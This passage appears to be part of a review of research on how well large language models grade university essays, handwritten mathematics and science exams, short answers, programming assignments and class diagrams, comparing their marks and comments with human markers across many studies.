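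These are correlations, and a longer essay may well be a better one. They show that machine marks are easier to predict than human marks from surface features of the writing, but not how the model would mark a weak essay that a student had padded. The pattern also varied by university. Machine marks were more strongly related than human marks to at least 27 of the 33 features at both Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, but to only 14 at Nottingham.

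### Fifty bioscience essays at one university

A smaller study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, August 2026), examines the components of the overall mark. The researchers wanted to know whether students could use ChatGPT to estimate the mark a draft would receive. They took 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words from a British bioscience module, chosen to cover as wide a range of marks as possible. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, which were weighted to give the overall mark.

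GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the same criteria under four conditions. In the first, the model received the rubric and an essay. In the second, it received the essays one after another in the same chat. The third and fourth conditions added human marks as guidance, on their own or with the markers' feedback.

The models' average overall marks looked plausible, ranging from 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it. Both extremes came from GPT-5.1 Instant, which was strict when it had only the rubric and an essay and generous when it marked the essays in sequence. This change, which a lecturer might not think of as a setting, moved the class average by about 11 points. Adding human marks and feedback helped a little in some cases, but the averages still tended to be too high.

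Agreement was worse for individual essays. Overall machine marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. The gaps were wider on single criteria, with marks for organisation ranging from 37 points too low to 40 too high. Errors on the seven criteria partly cancel in the weighted total, so an essay can receive an acceptable total but criterion marks that would baffle a student. For instance, GPT-4o marked content an average of 16 points too high in the condition with sequential essays.

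Kay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the marks and estimated that the machine would give about 16 points more than a human to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 13 points fewer to one the human marked at 80. The machine's marks would then be about 66 and 67, almost eliminating a 30-point gap between the bottom of the 2:2 band and an outstanding First.

The design exaggerates the narrowing of the gap to some extent, because the essays were chosen for one person's extreme marks, which contain more of that person's errors. But this alone could reduce a 30-point gap to one point only if the human marks were almost pure chance.

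Kay and colleagues suggest that machine marks may be compressed because of how rubrics are worded. Many rubrics separate the top bands only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers learn to interpret. More concrete descriptions might help, but they may not be enough. In the main test of the British psychology study, Claude and Gemini compressed the marks even though they had no rubric. The team had left it out because its trials favoured prompts without one.

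### Comparisons with two human markers

*Can AI Grade Like a Human?* (Zacharis and Papadakis, 2025) compared an AI system with two trained raters. All three independently scored 91 essays from teacher-education courses at two Greek universities, using the same rubric. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.88 between the two humans, but 0.41 and 0.28 between the AI and each human. The close agreement between the raters makes human error a much less likely explanation for the AI's different marks than it would be if each essay had only one human mark.

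The markers agreed so closely that noise in their marks can explain little of the AI's low agreement with them. By the square-root rule, a grader with no error of its own could correlate at about 0.94 with either of them. The AI's scores were 2.7 to 3.3 points too high on average, and it overscored weak work and underscored strong work, as in the British studies. The high average accounts for part of the low ICC, because Zacharis and Papadakis used the absolute-agreement version, which counts such a difference as disagreement. Lowering all the marks would fix that part, but they would still be too bunched together.

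The Greek figures also show the danger of relying on one marker. The AI's agreement with one rater was moderate (kappa 0.37), but its agreement with the other was practically nil (0.02). A comparison with only the first rater would have made the AI's marking look respectable.

Other comparisons on real essays have found similar results. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 67 Italian essays from a university psychology course, scored for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility. According to Corsi and colleagues' summary, the models' agreement with the instructors was sometimes not statistically significant. In the United States, *Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) compared eight instructors with ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o on 186 student essays.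 The models marked weaker essays more leniently than the instructors did, and stronger essays more harshly.

### Studies that found close agreement

The best-known favourable result comes from Flodén's *Grading exams using large language models*, in which ChatGPT graded answers from three Master's-level exams. Kay and colleagues cite it for a strong correlation between ChatGPT's grades and the teachers', but AlGhamdi reports more mixed results from the same study. ChatGPT 3.5 graded 463 answers three times each, and 70% of its scores were within 10% of the teacher's, but only 31% were within 5%. The weighted kappa for letter grades was 0.41. ChatGPT's main failing was that, unlike the teachers, it gave credit for answers to a related but different question.

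Flodén's study therefore looks favourable or unfavourable depending on which number is quoted. It is also dated, since ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, but newer models do not seem to have solved the problem on essays. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5. However, the March 2026 models did not reach a QWK of 0.70 at any of the three British universities, and Kay and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Instant performed much like GPT-4o.

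Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) report a more recent and stronger favourable result from South Korea in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*. Two instructors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high each scored the same 930 written responses from courses in prompt engineering, Photoshop and AI video production. They gave 0 to 3 on each of five criteria, for a total out of 15. The ICC was 0.82 between the two instructors, 0.76 between the model and the instructors' average, and 0.70 and 0.77 between the model and each instructor separately.

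The model came close to human performance. On a 15-point scale, its scores averaged only 0.1 points below the instructors', and its mean absolute error was 1.6 points, against 1.4 between the two instructors. Some features of the study helped the model agree with the instructors. As the authors point out, the average of two instructors' scores is a steadier target than either score alone. They also kept students who had submitted nothing as zeros, which widens the spread of scores and adds cases on which everyone agrees. Individual scores still differed a good deal. For 95% of responses, the model's score is expected to fall between 4.2 points below and 4.0 points above the instructors' average. The instructors were not much closer to each other, with a range of 3.9 below to 2.6 above.

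In both the Greek and Korean studies, two humans agreed well with each other, but only the Korean model agreed with the humans about as well. The studies used different versions of the ICC, but that matters little in the Korean case because the model was hardly more generous or severe than the instructors. The difference in task probably matters more. The Korean students explained a technique or described a workflow in answer to a set question, so a marker could look for particular content under each criterion. The Greek essays were complex coursework, and Zacharis and Papadakis concluded from a further analysis that the AI's scores reflected a narrower idea of quality than the humans' did.

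The gap seems to widen further for longer and more open work. Kay and colleagues cite Tensen, Carey and Grainger (2026), who asked a range of models to critique doctoral theses and found very poor alignment with human assessment. But length and openness cannot be the whole explanation, because the models agreed far better with the marks on the Cambridge exam essays than with those on the Nottingham coursework, although the Cambridge essays were nearly as long and just as much a matter of judgement.

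## How well do models grade short answers, mathematics and handwritten exams?

A calculus problem has a correct answer and a limited number of sensible ways to reach it, so an instructor can list in advance most of what should earn credit. Human markers agree more closely on such problems than on essays. The task also suits a language model better, because with the solution in the prompt, the model can compare the student's work with it instead of judging how good an argument is.

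Grading these questions still takes some judgement, because most of them give partial credit for a solution that goes wrong on the way. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, show how a rubric can break that judgement into yes-or-no decisions. One of their examples asks for every solution of sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. The rubric gives 2 points for applying the double-angle formula, 2 for factorising, 1.5 for one family of solutions, 2 for the other family and 0.5 for stating the full set. In the sample answer, the student reaches cos²(2x) = 1/3 but forgets the negative square root. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash credited everything except the 2-point family of solutions that depends on that root, and ordinary software added the points to get 6 out of 8.

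Students usually write these exams by hand, so the model must read the page before judging the work, and it can make mistakes at either stage. It may deduct a point from a correct solution because it misses a minus sign or because it rejects a valid method that the rubric doesn't list. Better scans and answer sheets can reduce reading errors, while fixing judgement errors requires a clearer rubric or a stronger model.

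### Typed short answers

Typed answers test a model's judgement alone, because it does not have to read handwriting. In *LLM-as-a-Grader*, Byun, Rajwal and Choi (2026) had GPT-4o grade five quizzes from a computational linguistics course of about 50 undergraduates at Emory University in the United States. Each quiz had 10 to 16 open questions, such as what high entropy indicates in a collection of texts. Each question was worth 0.2 points. The prompt contained the instructor's reference answer. Two doctoral students divided the human marking between them.

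GPT-4o's quiz score matched the human score exactly in 55% of 258 cases, was lower in 38.8% and was higher in 6.2%. The model tended to grade more strictly than the human even though it was prompted to give full marks to any answer containing one or two of the key ideas. The differences were small, averaging 0.07 points, or about a third of one question.

Byun and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.98, but the correlations for individual quizzes ranged from 0.62 to 0.97. The overall figure is higher because average scores differed between quizzes, from about 1.7 points on one to 3.0 on another. Both graders gave higher scores on the same quizzes, which raises the overall correlation even if they disagree on how students rank within a quiz.

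In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) studied a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia. The 119 students, most of them on a master's programme in computer science, answered 36 written questions across five take-home assignments. The team randomly assigned each answer from consenting students to one of six models or a teaching assistant, and a model's mark counted towards the student's grade unless the student asked for a human review.

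One study measured accuracy on 670 answers that TAs had marked, checking whether each model made the same decision as the TAs on each rubric criterion. Five of the models agreed with the TAs on 85% to 90% of these decisions, and the smallest model, Llama-8B, agreed on 75%. Accuracy fell as questions became harder. On the four hardest questions, where students averaged 40%, most models were clearly more generous than the TAs.

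Those four questions are a better test than the overall figure. Students averaged 92% or more on the 19 questions the team classed as trivial or easy, so a grader that credited almost everything would have looked accurate there. The team had also revised the wording of its rubrics after comparing GPT-4o's marks with the TAs' on the same answers, which probably inflated the results slightly.

Kim and colleagues compared o4-mini-high with two instructors on 930 written responses from three Korean courses. On the total score, the model agreed with the instructors' average slightly less than the instructors agreed with each other, but on each of the five criteria it agreed more. One possible explanation is that each instructor's errors on separate criteria partly cancelled in the total, while the model tended to err in the same direction on several criteria at once.

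Kim and colleagues also tried correcting the machine scores by fitting a straight line between machine and human scores for each course on 70% of the responses and applying it to the remaining 30%. The average error fell from 1.6 to 1.2 points out of 15, but the ICC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. The corrected scores were closer to the instructors' but not much better at distinguishing strong answers from weak ones, and disagreements remained near the grade boundaries.

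### Reading the page

A grading system can transcribe a handwritten page and then grade the transcript, or it can give the model an image of the page and ask for a mark directly. Transcription makes reading errors easier to find, because a person can compare the transcript with the page.

In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. The model converted each handwritten solution into LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and then graded it against a reference solution and rubrics. Reviewers judged the transcription good enough to grade for 88% of 3,851 answers. On a harder set of 171 solutions, the model's transcriptions were acceptable 84% of the time, compared with 55% for Mathpix, a commercial program for reading mathematics.

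Fractions inside fractions caused most of the failures in the harder set. When a student writes a over b over c, the length of each line shows which division comes first, and the order changes the value. The system also sometimes transcribed work that a student had crossed out, or dropped valid symbols next to it.

More worryingly, GPT-4.1-mini sometimes produced mathematics that the student had not written, including full solutions when an answer box was blank or nearly blank. Yu and colleagues largely stopped these invented solutions by stating the problem in the prompt and printing the words "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes. The model also corrected students' mistakes while transcribing their work, and still did so in up to 2% of samples after the team told it not to.

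These errors are hard to eliminate because the model uses the surrounding mathematics to guess what an unclear symbol must be. In one solution, it correctly recovered a faint minus sign in 1 − 2/3 that Mathpix missed. Such guesses help students with poor handwriting, but they can also hide real mistakes.

A system that grades directly from the image can make the same mistakes. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, occasionally saw a model invent content for answers students had left blank. They added a separate check that an answer exists before grading. These cases were too rare to affect the average error, so an instructor who looked only at agreement statistics would have missed them.

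### Calculus quizzes at Irvine

The Irvine study's main comparison covers two calculus courses with nearly 800 students in spring 2025. The TAs' marks were official, and students saw the model's marks and comments for reference only. Across 3,945 answers to individual questions, the model's marks averaged 0.40 points lower than the TAs'. The average gap ranged from about 0.5 to 1.1 points depending on the quiz, and between 68% and 86% of the model's marks were within one point of the TA's.

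That margin is generous, because at least one question was worth only three points. For most questions, the system also graded each answer against two rubrics, a fixed checklist and a more flexible one, and kept the higher mark. It was still stricter than the TAs. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the large gaps where the system gave the lower mark to misread handwriting or lenient TAs.

More than twenty independent reviewers, including graduate, undergraduate and advanced high-school students, checked the model's marks and comments. They rated 80% of its evaluations fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect. Some of the incorrect evaluations stemmed from bad transcriptions. The model also repeatedly took points off valid methods that the rubric did not mention and was too lenient towards explanations that followed the familiar steps with faulty reasoning. The reviewers used the model's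 own rubrics to assess its output, so their approval is weaker evidence than a second set of blind marks would have been.

### Results by question type

Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) give the clearest breakdown by question type in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*. They used 296 students' papers from an exam at ETH Zurich, which had 46 parts worth 60 points in total. OpenAI's o4-mini received images of each exam page and the matching rubric page. Each part had one TA, who marked it for the whole class after marking about twenty answers with the instructor. Only the TAs' marks counted.

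AlGhamdi provides a second breakdown, from a computer graphics course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia where students wrote their answers by hand in a mix of Arabic and English. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, graded 60 midterm papers with Claude Opus 4.6. Given a single instruction, it split nearly all the papers among ten copies of the model and finished in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, had marked 35 of the papers without seeing the model's marks, and used 20 of them to measure agreement.

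The table gives the share of marks that matched the human mark exactly.

| Type of question | Chemistry exam (o4-mini) | Computer graphics exam (Claude Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69% | 99% |
| Short written answer | 74% | 65% |
| Longer explanation or analysis | 80% (one question) | 59–62% |
| Chemical equation | 66% | – |
| Calculation | 65% | – |
| Symbolic formula | 65% | – |
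| Drawing | 56% (one question) | 55% (one question) |
| Lines or points on a graph | 33% (one question) | – |
| Several types combined | 36% | – |

The chemistry exam was marked in quarter points, which makes exact agreement hard to reach, and the average error was only 0.21 points per part. Cvengros and Kortemeyer conclude that the model graded text and chemical equations more reliably than numerical and graphical answers. The evidence for text and graphs is fairly clear, although the exam had only one long answer, one drawing and one graph.

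The evidence that the model graded equations better than calculations is weaker, since the rates of exact agreement were 66% for equations and 65% for calculations. The gap was wider on a measure that gives rare marks as much weight as common ones and adjusts for the number of possible marks. On that measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, equations scored 0.50, calculations 0.34 and the graph question −0.10, which is worse than guessing.

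Multiple-choice questions show how much reading matters, because the answer key leaves a grader almost nothing to judge. The chemistry model sometimes misjudged which box a student had crossed. It also failed to apply a rule that no question could score below zero. Claude did much better on simpler questions where students circled one option, but it still had trouble with corrections. When one student circled the right answer, crossed it out and circled a wrong one, Claude gave the mark for the deleted choice. It graded an identical correction properly on another question in the same paper.

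Other errors in the chemistry exam were clearly errors of judgement. For the formation of sodium hydride, o4-mini gave full marks to an equation whose charges did not balance. Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out that students seldom complain about undeserved marks, so appeals would not expose mistakes like this. Occasionally the model graded an answer correctly when the TA did not. One student named the product of a radioactive decay as Ti (titanium) when the answer was Tl (thallium). The model gave no credit, but the TA, who probably misread the letters, gave full credit.

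Claude also credited some answers that used the right vocabulary without explaining anything. AlGhamdi found that, on questions about how the grey values in an image map control the appearance of a surface, students could earn marks for mentioning "smooth" and "rough" without describing the mechanism. The Irvine reviewers similarly complained that faulty reasoning could earn undeserved credit when it took a familiar form.

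### Marks that run too high or too low

Claude's total marks correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's and were on average 0.68 higher, with an average error of 0.85 marks out of 20. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because AlGhamdi reviewed the larger disagreements and changed some marks before calculating the figures. Seven of the 18 changed marks were Claude's and eleven were AlGhamdi's, and eight of those eleven were raised to match Claude's.

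AlGhamdi left the marks on the other 15 papers unchanged. Claude graded those papers twice, a week apart, and its marks averaged 1.18 points higher than AlGhamdi's the first time and 1.37 the second. The two samples came from different students, so the adjustments may not explain the whole difference between them. The unadjusted figures are still a better guide to what an instructor would see on a first attempt. The course set its grade boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 marks, so an extra mark could easily move a student up a grade.

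On the chemistry exam, by contrast, the machine's mark was lower than the TA's on 24% of parts and higher on 14%. It averaged 0.08 points lower per part, which adds up to nearly four points out of 60 over the exam's 46 parts. The Emory and Irvine marks were also too low on average. The studies differ in model, rubric and local marking habits, so an instructor cannot predict from any of them whether a new system will mark too high or too low.

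### Why totals look better than their parts

In the chemistry exam, the TAs' marks explained 61% to 85% of the variation in the machine's marks on each of the six problems, but 91% of the variation in its total scores. Errors on single problems partly cancelled out in the total, as they did for the criterion marks on the bioscience essays.

Schaus and Ronval report the strongest large-scale results for total marks. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 1,752 handwritten mathematics papers from the June 2026 entrance exam for civil engineering degrees in French-speaking Belgium, so the results don't come from a university course. Across the four subjects, correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, and the average error ranged from 4.7% to 7.1% of the maximum score.

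That error is about the same size as the models' errors on psychology essays at Cambridge and Nottingham, but the entrance exam marks were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 21% to 24% of the scale. If both sets of marks were roughly bell-shaped, giving every candidate the average mark would be off by an average of about 17% to 19% of the scale on the entrance exam and about five points at Nottingham. The model did far better than that in mathematics but barely better on the Nottingham essays.

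The largest collection of graded pages is in physics, where Pathak and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade 520 submissions totaling 10,364 pages. Of these submissions, 480 came from the selection process for India's Physics Olympiad team, and only 40 came from a university course, as final exams in quantum mechanics. In the first round, the course grades based on the model's marks matched the official grades for 26 of the 40 students. After the team revised the model's instructions, the number rose to 34, and the other six were one step away on a nine-step scale. The team based the revisions on disagreements in these same papers, so the gain might be smaller on a new exam.

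### Partial credit and diagrams

Pathak and colleagues, working mostly with Olympiad papers, found that partial credit was much harder for the model to grade than full credit or none. In the second round, the model gave full marks to 87% of the question parts that the examiners had given full marks, and zero to 80% of those they had given zero. When the examiners had given partial credit, the model also gave partial credit in 86% of cases, but the same amount in only 33%.

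A rubric cannot list every way of being partly right. In the Zurich exam, TAs often gave points for a serious attempt with a sensible approach, even when the rubric did not provide for it. They were also lenient when a student made an early mistake but did the later steps correctly with the wrong figure. To mark such an answer fairly, a grader has to redo the later calculation with the student's figure and avoid deducting points twice. Pathak and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could recognise an early mistake but sometimes applied this rule differently from the examiners.

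People find partial credit difficult too. Pathak and colleagues cite a study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) in which four instructors scored 20 physics answers. Their agreement on middling answers, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.28 with a general rubric and 0.89 with a checklist. Middling answers differ less from one another, which lowers an ICC, but the improvement with the checklist shows that the general rubric was a large part of the problem.

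When a model grades a diagram, reading the answer is hard to separate from judging it. The meaning of a drawing depends on position, shape and which label belongs to which line, whereas the meaning of text depends mostly on the order of the symbols. One question in the Zurich exam asked students to sketch the electrons in a nickel compound as arrows on energy levels. A student drew the correct sketch with a vertical energy axis beside it, but o4-mini counted the axis as another electron and gave no marks. A printed grid can also make graph questions harder to grade, because the model processes the grid lines along with the student's own.

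Claude had a similar problem with the drawings in the computer graphics exam. One student joined two points that should have stayed separate and wrote "not stripes" beside the figure. Claude gave full marks, apparently because of the note. It also accurately explained the mistake in only 3 of 11 cases where a student had lost marks on a drawing, compared with more than 90% on every other type of question.

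Some errors in grading diagrams come from the rubric. One Olympiad question asked for a graph of temperature against entropy during a heating and cooling cycle, with half a point for the correct shape. GPT-5.5 was given a solution with the correct graph but often awarded the half point to curves that bent the wrong way. The researchers then specified which lines had to be vertical, how the others had to curve, and which temperatures had to be highest and lowest. GPT-5.5 stopped awarding the half point in the cases they had identified, so it could already read the curves but had not treated their direction as a condition for the mark.

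Perš and colleagues also had to spell out what mattered in a drawing. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to grade a 20-minute electronics quiz from a class of about 15 students in Ljubljana. For a question that asked for a circuit diagram, they told the models to check how the components were connected and to ignore which way round the student had drawn the circuit. The system's marks differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100 on average. When the team removed the lecturer's reference solution from the prompt, the marks became systematically too high.

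Newer models may have narrowed the gap between diagrams and other work. In the second round of the physics study, the average error on diagrams was 7.7% of the available marks, about the same as on numerical answers and lower than the 9.1% on derivations. Written explanations of physical concepts had the largest error, at 10.7%. They were also the most over-marked type in the first round, when GPT-5.5's marks were too high by 13% of the marks available. Text was the easiest material for o4-mini to grade on the chemistry exam, but those questions mostly asked for facts and short descriptions, while the physics questions asked students to justify a conclusion.

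## How reliable are machine marks and comments on students' code?

An instructor can run a student's program to see whether it works, which is impossible with an essay. For most programming exercises, the instructor writes tests that each pair an input with the output a correct program should produce. An autograder runs the tests in seconds, so even a very large course can let students try as often as they like.

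Passing tests is only part of what instructors mark. *JorGPT* (Cisneros-González, Gordo-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from an introductory C course at a Spanish university that always multiplied by 12 instead of by the first number the user entered. Its output would be right only if that number was 12, so it would fail nearly any set of tests. Marking based only on tests might give it no more than an empty file, but the instructor gave it 8 out of 10.

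An autograder can give partial credit only for the tests a program passes or for features that someone decided in advance to check. It also can't explain a failure. The student sees the expected output beside the wrong one but isn't told which line to change. Many courses add a linter, a program that enforces fixed style rules such as consistent spacing, but a linter can't judge whether a comment in the code explains anything.

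Tests also miss faults that the instructor did not anticipate. Grandel, Schmidt and Leach (2025), in *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments*, found that a student's program at Vanderbilt University in the United States left a loop by shutting itself down, a fault the course's tests had not caught.

Because a language model processes code as text, it can give credit for a sound approach, comment on structure and naming, and describe a fault in words. But a model that only reads a program can misjudge what the program will do, especially with unusual inputs. Coding agents such as Claude Code can run programs, but the models in the studies below graded and commented from the text alone.

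### Reproducing an autograder's decisions

The largest comparison with autograders comes from Codio, which runs a platform for teaching programming. *One Workflow to Grade Them All* (Chandarana and Ramachandra, 2026) used 70 Python exercises from an open online course, so the learners were not necessarily university students. Claude Sonnet 3.7 first turned each check in the existing autograders into a written criterion. The researchers could extract the tests for 68 exercises, and the criteria matched the original checks one to one in 67 of these.

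The model then judged 14,000 past submissions against the criteria, using an example solution for reference. It agreed with the autograder on 96% of 40,956 decisions. The researchers had deliberately included many failing submissions, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed on only 69%.

Most of the disagreements went in the student's favour. The model approved 1,378 of the 12,703 criteria that the autograder had failed, or about one in nine, but rejected fewer than 1% of those that the autograder had passed. Some tests may have rejected valid solutions. In other cases the written criterion may have left out a requirement, or the model may have missed the fault. Chandarana and Ramachandra did not sort the disagreements by cause, so the model's true error rate is unknown.

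An instructor who already has good tests gains little from a model that reproduces 96% of the tests' results, so the benefit would have to come from the explanations the model writes for each failed criterion. Chandarana and Ramachandra read a sample of these explanations and found that they usually identified the specific problem and suggested a next step, but did not measure accuracy across the whole set.

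### Strict models and generous teachers

Agreement was much lower when Jukiewicz (2025) compared models with teachers in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*. Eighteen models each graded the same 6,081 answers to test questions, collected over four years in an introductory programming course for cognitive science students in Poznań, Poland. The prompt told each model to work out its own solution, compare it with the student's, and mark the answer as correct (1), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

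The models agreed with one another far more than with the teachers. Jukiewicz defined the consensus as the most common mark among the 18 models, and 12 of them had an ICC above 0.8 with it. The models' ICCs with the teachers ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.47 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The consensus figures are somewhat inflated, because each model's own marks count towards the consensus and several of the models come from the same company. Jukiewicz also points out that models that share a mistake will agree with one another.

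The teachers marked more generously than every model. They gave full marks to 63% of the answers and averaged 0.73, while the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. Jukiewicz used the absolute-agreement version of the ICC, so this difference in generosity lowers the ICC figures.

The consistency version can instead be estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, and is about 0.49 for each of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to have come closest to the teachers because it was the most generous model, not because it was better at telling strong answers from weak ones. GPT-4.1 nano would still be well behind, at about 0.32.

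With an ICC of 0.49, much of the disagreement can't be due to differences in strictness. Teachers may have given credit for what a student was trying to do, or overlooked faults when they were tired. The models may have rejected code that worked. Test results could have settled many of these cases, but the comparison did not include them.

### Checking the disagreements

Grandel and colleagues went back to the students' code when the machine and the human grader disagreed. Their tool gave GPT-4 a list of specific requirements, each with an example of correct and incorrect code. For each one, GPT-4 had to find the relevant part of the student's program and judge whether it met the requirement. It made 22,175 such judgements on assignments from three Java courses at Vanderbilt, with 26, 44 and 168 students.

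GPT-4 correctly judged whether students had met a requirement 98.2% of the time. However, students had met the requirement in 95.6% of cases, so a grader that approved everything would have been right almost as often. Of the 1,364 requirements that GPT-4 reported as unmet, 392 (29%) had been met. On one assignment, about two-thirds of such reports were wrong.

By the researchers' count, GPT-4 missed no mistakes. They started from the original human marks and corrected them where GPT-4 had flagged a mistake that the grader had overlooked, so code with a mistake that both overlooked would still count as correct. The result is useful because it shows that GPT-4 caught every mistake the human graders caught, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 caught every mistake in the code.

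In the introductory course, 519 of the 805 mistakes in the corrected record were flagged only by GPT-4 and not by the human graders. Of these, 355 concerned missing or uninformative comments in the code, and only 25 concerned whether the program worked. Grandel and colleagues suggest that the undergraduate graders were inexperienced and perhaps overworked. Some may also have seen a thin comment and decided that it wasn't worth a deduction. In either case, human marks on style are an unreliable standard for judging a machine.

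Results also varied by model. On a sample of 40 submissions containing 30 mistakes, GPT-4o raised 11 false alarms and GPT-4 raised 22, and neither missed a mistake. Claude Opus and Mistral Large 2 each missed five. The team had developed its prompts with GPT-4, which may have disadvantaged the other companies' models. All four models are now several generations old.

In the Polish and Vanderbilt studies, models marked more strictly than people, whereas the Codio model marked more leniently than the tests. The studies used different models and tasks, but the pattern is plausible because a test gives nothing for a nearly correct program, while a teacher may give most of the marks. A model that gives some credit will therefore seem lenient compared with the test and strict compared with the teacher.

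### A formula fitted to the instructor's marks

In the Spanish study, Cisneros-González and colleagues had six models grade 672 C submissions on five criteria, including logic, documentation and readability. The main results are an adjusted R² of 0.92 and an average error of 0.46 points out of 10. Neither figure compares the models' own marks with the instructor's, so although the agreement appears much closer than in the Polish study, these results don't establish that it is.

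The team used 547 of the submissions to fit a formula that predicts the instructor's mark from the marks of three models:

**Predicted mark = 0.31 + 0.36 × DeepSeek + 0.10 × GPT-4o + 0.54 × o3-mini**

R² is the share of the variation in the instructor's marks that the formula accounts for. Fitting sets the formula's weights and constant to bring its predictions as close as possible to the instructor's marks, so R² does not reflect consistent harshness or generosity in the model's marks. If a model gave every student exactly half the instructor's mark, a fitted formula would double the model's marks and reach an R² of 1. With a pass mark of 5 out of 10, however, the model's own marks would fail every student whose instructor's mark was below 10.

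The paper prints the raw marks for three submissions:

| Submission | Instructor | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek | Qwen-Plus | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good program | 10 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Program that multiplies by 12 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Very poor program | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

All five models noticed the faulty multiplication and took off more marks for it than the instructor did. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, and over the whole set Gemini's marks tended to be higher than the instructor's. But the models ranked the programs in much the same order as the instructor. Across all the submissions, the correlation with the instructor's marks was above 0.9 for DeepSeek, Qwen-Plus and o3-mini. The instructor's marks ranged widely, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in Poznań, where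 most answers earned full marks.

An instructor with enough marked work can legitimately use a fitted formula, like the correction that Kim and colleagues applied to the Korean responses. The fairest test of the formula is on submissions that were not used to fit it, and on 125 of these the average error was 0.54 points. The team also reports that 90% of the predictions were within half a point of the instructor's mark.

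Together, those two figures imply some large errors. Even if every accurate prediction was off by the full half point, the remaining 10% must have been off by 0.9 points on average. If the accurate ones were typically off by a quarter of a point, the rest were off by about three points. In most of these cases, the formula failed a student whom the instructor had passed.

### Class diagrams, one criterion at a time

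Programming courses also ask students to design software before they write it. A class diagram, usually drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML) notation, shows the kinds of object a program will handle and how they relate. Markers cannot check a design by running tests, because there is no program yet, and several designs can be equally good.

*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six models with teaching assistants on 92 class diagrams from a first-year software design exam. Students had to model the business of a fictional electricity supplier, and the rubric had 40 criteria worth up to one point each. Three assistants divided the diagrams among themselves. All six models were open-weight, so a university can run them on its own computers without sending students' work to an outside company.

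The students drew their diagrams with a tool that saves them as structured data, which the researchers' software converted into a written description. The models therefore did not have to read an image, unlike o4-mini in the chemistry exam. Even so, they matched the TAs on only 85% to 89% of the criteria, differing on about five or six per diagram.

Accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. The models were right 97.5% of the time about whether a required class, such as "Charging Station", was present. They were right 84.7% of the time about links between classes and 82.7% of the time about multiplicities, the numbers on a link that show, for example, that a station has many charging ports but each port belongs to one station. Accuracy was lowest, between 55% and 60%, on criteria about a maintenance operator introduced near the end of the exam question. The researchers suspect that the models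 gave less weight to material late in the question.

As in the chemistry exam, some errors cancelled out in the totals. Correlations with the TAs' totals ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, and average errors from 3.2 to 4.4 points out of 40. But consistent harshness adds up across criteria. Five of the six models marked lower than the TAs on average. The harshest, Qwen3-80B, gave 0.087 points less per criterion, or about 3.5 points less over the whole diagram.

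### How a comment on code can fail

A comment can be useless or harmful even when the mark beside it is right. A model commenting on the program that always multiplies by 12 might miss the error and praise the program. It might invent an error, such as warning of an endless loop when the loop does end. It might describe the real fault correctly but direct the student to the wrong location, such as the line that reads the input. Or it might supply the corrected line, which the student can paste in without working out what went wrong.

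Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, studied GPT-4o's comments on incorrect submissions in an online web development course. Students could rate each comment as good or poor. The researchers read the 31 comments rated poor and classified their faults, and some comments had more than one.

Twelve of the comments suggested a fix for an older version of the technology the course taught. Another twelve criticised code that did the same thing as the course's examples. In seven cases the model reported no problem with a program that was failing its tests, and in four it identified the wrong problem and missed the real one. Three of the poorly rated comments were correct.

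These counts show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Students cast only 45 votes in total, and those who voted "poor" had typically already submitted about eight attempts.

CodeStylist, a tool that comments on the style of students' programs before they hand them in, had a problem with comments that pointed to the wrong place in the code. Dickey, Vento and colleagues (2026), in *CodeStylist*, gave GPT-4o a course's written style rules and a student's program with numbered lines. Eighteen teaching staff from a C programming course at Purdue University in the United States tried the tool on programs of their own choosing.

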